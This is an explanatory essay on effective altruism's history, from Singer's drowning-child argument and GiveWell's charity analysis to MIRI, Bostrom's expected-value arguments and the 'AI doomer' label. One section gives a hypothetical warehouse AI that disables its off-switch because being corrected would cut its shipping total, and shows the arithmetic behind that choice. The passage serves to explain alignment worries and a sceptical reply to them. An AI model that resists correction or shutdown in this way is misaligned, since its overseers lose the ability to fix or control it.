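# How effective altruism turned to AI risk, and how its members came to be called "doomers"

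## The movement, the fear and the label

In mid-September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on the social network X. The effective altruism movement began by comparing charities, but *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the Trump administration's quarrel with it to a belief about AI. Many effective altruists think advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless researchers find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values, and many have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the leading AI companies. The administration wants to prevent AI regulation, partly because it fears falling behind China. Nolan and Forlini read its attacks on the movement as an attempt to discredit the wider public worry about AI, which opponents often call "AI doomerism".

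### What effective altruism is

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, gave effective altruism the closest thing it has to a standard definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) divides it into two projects. The research project uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. The practical project applies the findings to try to improve the world. Someone who reads cost-effectiveness studies but never acts on them takes part only in the research project, while someone who gives generously to whichever charity asks takes part in neither.

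The phrase about a given amount of resources leaves open how much anyone ought to give. MacAskill deliberately left a duty of sacrifice out of the definition so that people with different moral views could take part, and 80% of the movement's leaders agreed with this choice when asked in 2015. Ordinary members seem rather more moralistic. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5% called effective altruism a duty or an obligation and 37.7% called it an opportunity. However, anyone who wished could answer, and MacAskill treats the figures as only suggestive.

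MacAskill uses "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, as a working assumption that later argument could overturn. More precisely, he treats two possible worlds containing the same finite set of people as equally good if each person in one can be paired with a person in the other who is exactly as well off. A case of malaria is therefore just as bad for a stranger abroad as for a neighbour.

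The definition mentions neither malaria nor AI. Effective altruists are supposed to use research to choose among broad problems, which they call "cause areas". Some critics have taken "evidence" to mean only randomised trials. MacAskill rejects that reading, and gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of something no trial can measure. A movement willing to estimate such a quantity from models and argument may end up working on problems very different from malaria. By MacAskill's count, in 2016 the community protected 6.5 million children from malaria, spared 360 million hens from cages, and gave significant support to AI safety as a mainstream area of machine learning research.

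MacAskill designed the definition partly for its public value, so it is a poor guide to what members favour. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization* analysed about 1,850 responses and found that 35% of respondents rated AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty and 21% for animal welfare. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to causes concerned with the long-term future and 29.6% to people in need now. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% to long-term causes and 45.8% to people in need now. AI had become a leading concern by 2024, especially among highly engaged members, but most members did not rate it a top priority.

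### Rationalists and AI safety researchers

Journalists and politicians often treat effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers as one group. The rationalist community grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members want to reason better by noticing their own cognitive biases and holding beliefs as probabilities that change with the evidence. This doesn't require them to give money away. Yudkowsky also wrote at length about the dangers of AI, so people who came to LessWrong to read about psychology were likely to find his arguments about AI too.

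In the field of AI safety, technical researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, and policy specialists try to get companies and governments to manage the dangers. Effective altruists have funded much of this work, but people can do it without sharing their view of charity. Scribner notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) that neither Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. Time magazine, however, found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, came to the same fear while working at Google and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about it.

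People in the field also disagree with one another. In the standard picture, the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, records more opposition to this picture than the interviewer expected, though the sample is too small to show how common such dissent is.

People also move between the groups, or stop using one label and keep another. Mjreard, in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify solely as people working on AI safety. This is an insider's impression rather than a count. If it is right, surveys of effective altruists miss some of the people the movement brought to AI.

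### Existential risk and the alignment problem

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would not if the survivors could rebuild.

Longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, have an extra reason to worry about extinction because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. But people don't have to be longtermists to worry about it. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, the people now alive are reason enough to act, as one reader objected to Pedersen and Moss. Pedersen and Moss replied that respondents who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to "longtermist" causes. This is weaker evidence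 than it looks, because the survey's full name for that category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who feared only a catastrophe in the next decade would sensibly have chosen it. More convincingly, they also found that respondents who agreed that the very long-term future matters most tended to rate AI higher.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It arises because developers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing goals into them line by line. The system may learn something that only resembles what they wanted, just as a school that rewards test scores can turn out pupils who are good at tests without understanding the subject.

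With ordinary software, a mistake of this kind is a nuisance, because somebody notices and fixes it. AI safety advocates fear that a sufficiently capable system would interfere with the fix. Imagine a system that runs a warehouse and whose only goal is to ship as many orders as possible this week. It will ship 10,000 if it runs all week, but only 4,000 if the staff switch it off on Wednesday to correct a fault. It could disable the switch, but doing so would reduce the full week's total to 9,900. If *q* is the chance that the staff use a working switch, leaving the switch alone yields 10,000 − 6,000*q* orders on average. Disabling it is the better plan for shipping orders whenever *q* is above one in sixty.

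The machine in this example resists correction because correction would interfere with shipping orders, not because it fears death or wants power. Almost any other goal could lead to the same resistance. But the example assumes that the system plans ahead, knows about the switch and can reach it, and that nothing in its goal favours leaving the switch alone.

Sceptics dispute that last assumption. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued that intelligence does not come with a drive for self-preservation or dominance. In his view, evolution gave animals these drives, but machines did not evolve, and engineers can give them objectives that include staying within limits and deferring to people. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

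This is a sound reply to films about vengeful robots, but it is weaker against the warehouse example, which doesn't depend on an instinct to survive. LeCun can fairly say that a competent engineer would add a heavy penalty for touching the switch, and in the example a large enough penalty does reverse the result. The dispute is then about whether developers can make a trained system follow such a rule reliably, even in situations nobody foresaw, and whether they can check that it does before the system is too capable to correct.

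In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that month, expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. Both statements concern current methods and leave room for better ones, and Christiano's explicitly applies only if nobody finds them.

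Some of the feared catastrophes could happen even if AI does what it is told. People might use it to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure.

### p(doom)

AI researchers sum up these fears in a number called p(doom), after the mathematical notation for probability. It is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number expresses a degree of belief, not a frequency like the share of flights that crash, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are no past cases to count.

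Two people who give the same number may also mean different things by it. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction at over 10% within the next decade. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk over a century is about 0.1% a year. Dario Amodei's figure of 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. In 2023 Christiano gave about 20% for an AI takeover and nearly 50% for the broader possibility that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Hinton has put the chance of much the same event at more than 50% on his own judgment, and at 10% to 20% after allowing for the opinions of people who disagree.

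The number also sounds different to people outside AI laboratories. Axios explains that researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. But a passenger who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would reasonably leave the plane. Even if "10%" means "we do not know", it isn't reassuring, because uncertainty about whether something is safe is ordinarily a reason to hold off using it.

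The writer Isaac King argues that professing a high p(doom) also marks the speaker as belonging to a particular group. *What is "p(doom)"?*, a page on AISafety.info, a reference site run by volunteers and specialists, cites his argument. It also reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her p(doom), but said her figure was about 15% rather than zero.

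### Three meanings of "AI doomer"

An optimist can therefore have a higher p(doom) than some of the people whom critics call doomers. The word "doomer" is older than the debate about AI, and people who apply it to AI don't all mean the same thing. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer.

The mildest view is that catastrophe is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies hold this view. A much smaller group, which includes Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, thinks catastrophe is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The bleakest view is that catastrophe is inevitable and resistance pointless. In arguments over climate change, "doomer" often means someone who believes this, but the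 belief is uncommon among people who worry about AI.

Suppose an engineer called Priya has a p(doom) of 10% and has left a job in advertising to design tests that catch dangerous behaviour in AI models before their release. She is a doomer if the word means someone who thinks catastrophe is plausible enough to act on. She isn't one if it means someone who expects catastrophe, since she thinks it nine times as likely that there will be none. Nor is she one if it means someone who has given up, because she would have no reason to test models if she thought nothing could change the outcome.

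The word "doomer" causes confusion when a speaker shifts from one meaning to another. Priya would agree that she is a doomer in the mild sense. A listener who knows the word from climate politics may then conclude that she is a fatalist, though nobody has offered any evidence of it. The word's negative tone makes this shift easier. According to TechTarget, a technology news publisher, people use it more often as a pejorative than to describe themselves.

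Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with Yudkowsky's institute, has proposed replacing "doomer" with four terms based on the probability of doom a person assigns, but they have not caught on. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. People below 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". Priya and Khan would both be AGI-wary.

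Even a precise range of estimates would not show what a person wants done about AI. Priya might favour an international halt to the most advanced AI, while a colleague with the same 10% estimate might prefer to join a leading company and build the technology carefully before a more reckless rival does. AISafety.info points out that "doomer" conflates these two questions, so that people mistake an estimate of danger for a position on policy.

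## 2006 to 2012: a movement about cost-effective giving

The founders of effective altruism started by asking what people in rich countries owe to people in poor ones. In November 1971, while about nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote an essay arguing that people who could afford to help them and didn't were acting wrongly. Nearly forty years later, the essay inspired another philosopher, Toby Ord, to help found one of the movement's first organisations.

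### The drowning child

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) begins with the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. Singer offers no argument for this and tells anyone who disagrees to stop reading. His second premise is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The third, a factual one, is that people in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving to famine relief, often by giving up only something like new clothes they don't need to keep warm. It follows that they ought to give the money, and that keeping it is wrong.

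To support the principle, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes is trivial compared with the child's life. Almost everyone agrees, usually without noticing what else the principle implies. It applies regardless of distance, so a stranger in Bengal has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. It also applies when other people could help, so he ought to rescue the child even if others are standing around the pond doing nothing.

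Singer argues that a person can owe more than £5 even if £5 from everybody would be enough for the refugees. The £5 limit would hold if everybody did give that much, but they don't, so a sixth pound still prevents suffering.

The strong version of Singer's principle requires people to give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. Singer thinks this version is correct, but he also offers a moderate one, which lets people stop before they sacrifice anything morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that someone could sincerely regard dressing fashionably as morally significant. In a later postscript, Singer conceded that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid. Effective altruists didn't have to settle how much people should give, because MacAskill's definition doesn't specify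 an amount, so they could accept that distance doesn't matter without accepting Singer's standard of sacrifice.

A person at the pond can see the child and knows what will save her, whereas a donor to famine relief has to trust that the money will reach somebody and do some good. Singer gave this difficulty little space in 1971, because he thought expert observers could direct aid to Bengal almost as well as to the next street. In his postscript, he added that people should give whatever type of aid is most effective, and that agricultural development is usually a better long-term investment than food. He also replied that people who thought famine relief would only postpone starvation unless population growth slowed ought to fund population control instead. On his view, then, the kind of aid people should fund changes with the evidence. But he gave donors no method for telling which kind,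 or which charity, was best.

### GiveWell and Giving What We Can

In 2006, eight friends who worked in finance began looking for such a method in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), charities rarely published useful information about whether their work succeeded, and private foundations refused to share what they had learned. Two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and founded GiveWell to do the research full time. It investigates charities, recommends a few to donors and publishes its reasoning.

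Ord, who worked at Oxford, came to the subject through moral philosophy. As a student, he often heard the retort that if he believed what he said about ethics, he should give all his money to people starving in Africa. His friends meant this to show that his position was absurd, but he gradually came to find the suggestion sensible. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he thought the charity Fred Hollows Foundation could cure a person of blindness for about £24. He calculated that if he became a professor and kept living like a student, he could pay for about 42,000 cures over his lifetime, for a total of roughly £1 million.

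Ord launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with his wife, Bernadette Young, and MacAskill. Its members pledged to give at least 10% of their income to charity until they retired. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, 64 people joined within a year and pledged a total of $21 million, an average of about $330,000 each. That total was a forecast of what they would give over their careers, and little of it had yet reached a charity.

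Giving What We Can's early pledge was only about poverty. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whose wife once ran the organisation, traced the pledge's wording in *GWWC Pledge History* (2023). The oldest version he could find, from July 2011, commits members to give to whichever organisations can most effectively "fight poverty in developing countries". Giving What We Can opened the pledge to every cause only in late 2014, after an argument in which some members feared that the change would dilute what the group stood for.

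### How cost-effectiveness analysis works

The pledge commits members to finding the most effective organisations, so they need a way to compare, say, a malaria programme with a blindness programme. Health economists use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which measures how much healthy life a condition takes away. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) gives the example of a condition that leaves someone deaf for the last ten years of life and kills them five years early. The early death counts as 5 DALYs. Deafness has a severity weight of 33.3%, where 100% would be as bad as death, so ten years of it count as 3.33 DALYs, for a total of 8.33.

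The next step is to divide the cost of a treatment by the DALYs it prevents. If a vaccine against this condition costs $1,000 for each case it prevents, it costs $1,000 ÷ 8.33, or about $120, per DALY. Anyone can then compare the vaccine with a treatment for a very different disease, provided both sets of figures are right.

Ord applies the method to five ways of spending money on HIV and AIDS. The estimates come from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large compendium that the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies produced with money from the Gates Foundation. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, prevents 0.02 DALYs per $1,000. Antiretroviral drugs do about 50 times as much good for the same money, and preventing mothers from passing on the virus during pregnancy does five times as much good as the drugs. Distributing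 condoms does about twice as much good as that, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers does about twice as much good as distributing condoms. Before rounding, education does 1,400 times as much good per dollar as surgery.

A health minister with $1 million to spend could therefore prevent about 20 DALYs with the surgery, 1,000 with antiretroviral drugs, 5,000 by protecting babies during pregnancy, or 28,000 through education. Moving the whole budget from drugs to education would gain 27,000 years of healthy life at no extra cost. In this sense, Ord calls cost-effectiveness a moral matter. But people who are already ill would go without drugs, and the calculation gives them no special weight.

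The 108 interventions in the compendium range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best is 15,000 times as good as the worst and 60 times as good as the median. Ord admits that the severity weights are disputable and that reasonable changes to them could alter an estimate by up to a factor of two. He argues that this hardly matters when the options differ by a factor of a hundred.

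His most famous illustration shows how easily such factors can go wrong. Ord wrote that the $40,000 or so it costs to train a guide dog and its owner in the United States could cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, at less than $20 each. Kaufman recalls in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023) that the comparison was common in early effective altruism, and Singer used it in a TED talk in 2013. But *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* points out that blindness from trachoma is irreversible. Surgery can only prevent it, and most patients would not have gone blind without the operation. GiveWell (2009) had already estimated that preventing one case costs well over $1,000, assuming that 5% of patients would otherwise go blind and that half of operations fail to last. At that price, $40,000 would save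 the sight of fewer than 40 people. Most donors would still prefer that to one guide dog, but it is less than a fiftieth of the number Ord gave.

### The deworming error

GiveWell found a worse mistake in the compendium itself. The published estimate for treating children for intestinal worms was $3.41 per DALY, which made deworming the second most cost-effective intervention, after hygiene promotion. The chapter had 18 authors, many of them leading experts. GiveWell's staff thought the figure looked too good, and after months of correspondence with six scholars they obtained the spreadsheet behind it. It contained five errors, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, as GiveWell reported in September 2011 in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*.

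Nearly all the supposed benefit came from preventing one symptom, a loss of mental ability caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted 45,060 of 208,530 Latin American children, or about 22%, as having this symptom. Its creator had misread a badly labelled table, which showed that 45,060 out of a million children were at risk. Only 5% of children at risk have the symptom, so the true share was about 0.23%.

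The severity weight was wrong as well, because an official list had two weights the wrong way round. A deficit of 5 to 10 IQ points therefore counted as 0.463, not far short of blindness at 0.6, when the correct weight was 0.024. Put together, these mistakes credited a year's treatment of this group with preventing about 20,900 DALYs from the symptom. With the right numbers, the figure is about 11. (The other two errors concerned whipworm, and one of them had made treatment look worse than it was.)

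Anyone who compared the spreadsheet with the official disease statistics could have seen the problem. If 22% of the region's 110 million children aged 5 to 14 had been so badly impaired, this one symptom would have accounted for 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official total for all roundworm symptoms worldwide was 915,000. GiveWell inferred that no independent expert had checked the calculation.

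The corrected figure left out lasting effects on children. GiveWell's own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY, low enough that it still called deworming highly promising. In the units of Ord's chart, the estimate for deworming fell from about 293 DALYs per $1,000 to 3, which is below the median, and then rose to between about 12 and 33.

People who would soon call themselves effective altruists disagreed about the lesson. GiveWell decided to put little weight on any estimate whose workings it couldn't check, including when choosing among its top charities. MacAskill, commenting under the post, said he would have thought errors like these very unlikely. But he warned against losing faith in cost-effectiveness estimates generally because one source had proved unreliable, and argued for spending more on research to improve them. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked on the long-term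 future, said that before the discovery he would have been about 97% sure that another highly rated estimate in the compendium did not contain simple errors amounting to a factor of 100, and that he was now 90% sure.

GiveWell replied to Beckstead that extreme estimates are more likely than ordinary ones to be wrong, because a large error in a treatment's favour moves it towards the top of the ranking. A donor who always picks the top entry will therefore pick overestimated treatments disproportionately often. In his 2013 essay, Ord allowed for error by supposing that the best treatments were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, which would still leave a 150-fold gap. But the deworming estimate was off by almost a hundredfold. One bad estimate doesn't erase the differences among the other 107 treatments, and it is hard to believe that they are all about equally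 good. But it makes the claim that one charity is a thousand times better than another much less credible than the claim that it is a good deal better.

### Careers and a name

Around 2010, Benjamin Todd, an Oxford student, reasoned that if some charities do a thousand times as much good as others, then presumably some careers do too. He had joined Giving What We Can about a week after hearing Ord speak. As he recalled on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022, he and MacAskill gave a talk on the idea in February 2011 to 20 or 25 people, about six of whom changed their careers completely. Over the summer, MacAskill and several of the listeners set up an organisation called High Impact Careers, and Todd soon took charge of it. That autumn they renamed it 80,000 Hours, after the number of hours in a career of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week.

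People remembered the talk for its discussion of "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job in order to donate much of the salary. MacAskill made the case in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), on a University of Oxford blog. A banker who earns £6 million over a career and gives away half can pay for several charity workers. If the banker had taken a charity job instead, they would have displaced another applicant who would have done much of the same good. The banker can also give to whichever cause is best, while a charity worker is tied to one employer. In the comments, Ben, a member of 80,000 Hours, gave a more modest example. A fundraiser at Oxfam might earn £30,000 a year. A management consultant on £100,000 could live on the same amount and use the other £70,000 to hire a better fundraiser.

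One reader said that the same reasoning applied to a philanthropic hit man. MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good. A hit man harms people as a means of earning money, while any harm a banker does is a side effect. This distinguishes the two cases, but it could still permit many harmful careers, as long as the harm is incidental and the donations are large enough.

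MacAskill was optimistic about the donations too. According to the post, each member of 80,000 Hours could expect to save more than 10,000 lives. Even a banker who gave away £3 million would reach that total only if every £300 saved a life, and by 2015 MacAskill was putting the cost of saving a life at $3,400. Todd insists that earning to give was never their only advice. His half of the talk covered research, government policy and persuading others, but he says nobody remembered it.

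By late 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to hire staff, so they planned to register as a single charity. They also had no good word for the kind of person they wanted to recruit, and usually used the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder". *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014) describes weeks of brainstorming, followed by a vote on the name among 17 people on 5 December 2011. The shortlist included the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Evidence-based Charity Association and the Big Visions Network. The Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin.

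The voters were naming a legal entity that they didn't expect the public to hear of, and MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on. In March 2012 Kaufman was still asking readers of *A Name for a Movement?* to help him choose, and he leaned towards "Smart Giving". By February 2013, he noted, people had settled on "effective altruism". Somebody had used that phrase on a wiki in 2003, and Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" once in 2007, but the movement took its name from the Oxford vote.

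### The objection from justice

Most of the rival names had referred to giving or charity, and critics objected to this focus on charity. In their view, severe poverty is largely a political problem. People are poor because others exploit them, exclude them from power or write trade rules against them, and buying bed nets doesn't change any of this. The critics also thought that the search for measurable results led donors to neglect politics further. Researchers can run a trial of a drug and count the children who recover, but they can't easily do the same for a land reform campaign, so charities that provide health care or cash rank highest and political groups seldom appear in the rankings.

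A reader of MacAskill's post on banking raised the objection early, writing that donations did not excuse inaction on the structural causes of inequality. Ben replied that the argument for earning to give "applies to ANY cause", including attempts to change those structures. If a political campaign does more good per pound than a health charity, effective altruists should fund the campaign, even if its success is uncertain and its effects are hard to measure.

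This is a good answer to a critic who thinks politics is a better way of reducing suffering, because effective altruists can then ask for evidence. That evidence is not always encouraging. In 2010, for example, the US Congress required companies to check whether their minerals came from conflict zones in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Activists in both countries later argued that the law had done little to stop the fighting and had made life much worse for miners. The answer is less satisfying to someone who thinks injustice matters in itself, because a DALY measures how much health a person loses, not whether anyone wronged them or whether they had a say in the remedy.

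Ord replies that equity matters, but usually less than the gap between a good treatment and a poor one. It may be worse to treat a million people in a fairly rich city than to divide the same treatment between the city and poorer villages, but not so much worse that 99% of the value is lost. He adds that his method counts a DALY the same whoever loses it, whereas cost-benefit analysis values a benefit by what people would pay for it and so favours the rich. This is persuasive when the gap really is a hundredfold. But if a gap that looks hundredfold might be only threefold, fairness could well decide the matter, so a donor who follows Ord has to know how large the gap really is.

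### Comparing whole problems

If the argument applies to any cause, effective altruists need a way to choose among causes, and cost per DALY isn't enough on its own. It works for treatments that somebody has already tried and priced. A neglected problem may have no such treatment, and perhaps no charity either. 80,000 Hours came to judge problems by their "scale", "neglectedness" and "solvability", according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*. Effective altruists often call solvability "tractability".

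Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on what others already spend, because the less they spend, the larger the percentage increase that one more dollar represents. If the factors are defined in this way, they multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

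good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

A hypothetical disease causes 10 million DALYs a year and already attracts $1 billion of spending. Increasing that spending by 1% would solve 0.1% of the problem. A second disease causes only 1 million DALYs a year and is half as tractable, since 1% more money would solve 0.05% of it, but the world spends just $5 million on it. A $100,000 donation to the first disease would raise spending by 0.01%, solve 0.001% of the problem and prevent 100 DALYs. The same donation to the second would raise spending by 2%, solve 0.1% of the problem and prevent 1,000 DALYs. The donation does ten times as much good there, even though the problem is smaller and harder to solve, because so little is already spent on it.

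This calculation can also be applied to problems other than disease, including those nobody has studied in a trial. Scale could be measured in animal suffering or the chance of a nuclear war, as long as the donor is willing to compare these with human health. A danger to all of humanity would score very highly on scale. If hardly anyone was working on it, it could outrank malaria even if progress was unlikely. Some of the movement's founders were already interested in AI when they were recommending bed nets and deworming pills, and this test gave them a way to compare work on AI with work on global health.

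It also requires numbers that nobody can look up. Even the deworming estimate, whose inputs came mostly from surveys and price lists, was wrong by a factor of almost 100. For a danger that has never occurred, all three factors may be partly guesswork, and errors in them multiply. If each is five times too high, the answer is 125 times too high.

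## 2000 to 2014: the case for AI risk, and whether it was there from the start

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, six years before GiveWell's founders began comparing charities. At first he wanted to hasten the "singularity", the hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence, and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, gave him money to speed up the development of AI. He then began to worry that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. By 2005, when the institute started work in Silicon Valley, its purpose was to identify and manage that danger, which most scientists in the field ignored.

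### Two institutes and a blog

The institute's staff pictured a future AI as a machine intelligent enough to maximize its utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world. They thought nobody would be able to stop it. Humans value only a small part of what such a formula could reward, so the staff expected almost any formula written without great care to lead to disaster. They called an AI with a safe formula "Friendly", and hoped to work out how to write such a formula before anyone else built the machine.

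The Singularity Institute was small. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. From 2006 it also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, initially with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2012 it sold the conference and its own name, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

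The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where academics could study existential risk. The subject also gained an audience through LessWrong, where Yudkowsky wrote about AI as well as reasoning.

The case for AI risk did not begin as an attempt to compare charities. But people who had learned from GiveWell to ask what a donated dollar achieves could ask the same about the Singularity Institute, and by 2010 several people had asked GiveWell for its opinion of the institute.

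### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom had already given a reason to think the dollar might achieve an enormous amount. His 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" argues that stars are burning energy a spacefaring civilisation could use to support people, so every year that humanity delays settling space, a vast number of possible lives go unlived. But reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, the essay argues, because the stars will last for billions of years. A short delay wastes only a small part of that future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

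Nearly a decade later, Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013) that on many theories of value, even a fairly small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value. Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people counts the same as saving ten for certain.

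Bostrom's most cautious figure leaves out space travel altogether. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10^16 more lives, or ten million billion. Suppose somebody reduces the risk of losing this future by a millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million:

10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

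That is 100 million lives in expectation. Saving that many people from malaria would cost $340 billion at $3,400 each, the price MacAskill gave in 2015.

His larger figure, 10^54 years of life or 10^52 lives of 100 years each, assumes that people spread through space and that human minds can run on computers. Boing Boing (2015) repeated it in a post about effective altruists for whom AI had made world poverty "a rounding error". Even if the figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and a donor cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20, or 10^30 lives, more than a hundred billion billion times the number of people now alive.

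The sum counts a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many people disagree, because they think it is good to improve people's lives but that no one is harmed when a possible person is never born. They would therefore leave nearly all of Bostrom's 10^16 lives out of the calculation.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

People who do value future lives may still distrust expected-value reasoning. Yudkowsky himself named this worry "Pascal's Mugging" in 2007. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to do an immense amount of good with it tomorrow. You put the chance of this at one in a trillion. The stranger then promises a thousand trillion times as much good as the money could do, so by expected value you ought to hand it over. Almost everyone thinks this reasoning is mistaken, though philosophers disagree about where it goes wrong.

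In the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a reader, Paul Crowley, asked Karnofsky whether even the most efficient charity for people alive today could match one that slightly reduced existential risk. Karnofsky agreed that, taken literally, it could not. But he saw "an enormous gulf" between this and the conclusion that donors should support existential-risk charities. He had discussed many of their proposals, but none had convinced him that it would do more for humanity's survival than everyday good works, which leave the world richer and better educated. He was also bothered that the argument would sound equally good almost regardless of the facts about the world, the project or the people running it.

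Beckstead compared existential-risk work to voting. In some swing states, a single vote has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. Cutting existential risk by 1% would save 70 million expected lives even if only people already alive counted, so he thought it more important than a good election result. A one in 10 million chance of making that cut is equivalent to reducing the risk by one in a billion, and he believed a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that.

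Karnofsky replied that he did not object to low probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but here he had no number, only a feeling that success was very unlikely. Beckstead said that a person can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some low threshold. For example, he couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more.

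This is a good answer for the risk itself but a less good one for the charity, because a minimum estimate of the danger doesn't give a minimum estimate of how much a particular organisation will reduce it. The organisation might achieve nothing, and another commenter, Ian Turner, pointed out that its efforts might even bring about the catastrophe.

### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the value of future people and the use of expected value, but disputes the calculation. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he bases his objection on the fact that surviving this century doesn't guarantee humanity a billion years, since it must also survive every century after that.

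If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would last four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). Eliminating only this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1% per century, doing so would raise the average from 99 to 100, so the gain is just one century in both cases.

This greatly changes the result of Bostrom's cautious example. At a risk of 20% per century, if humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one, with a billion lives in each. Cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million would therefore save an expected 50 lives, instead of 100 million.

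The larger number holds only if the risk falls almost to zero once the present danger has passed, and stays there. A billion years is ten million centuries, and to have even odds of lasting that long, humanity could face a risk of no more than about one in 14 million per century. Some longtermists expect such a fall. They think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer once it has spread to other planets or has a well-behaved superintelligence to protect it. They may be right, but this is a further prediction about the very distant future, and the higher they think the risk is now, the steeper the fall they have to predict.

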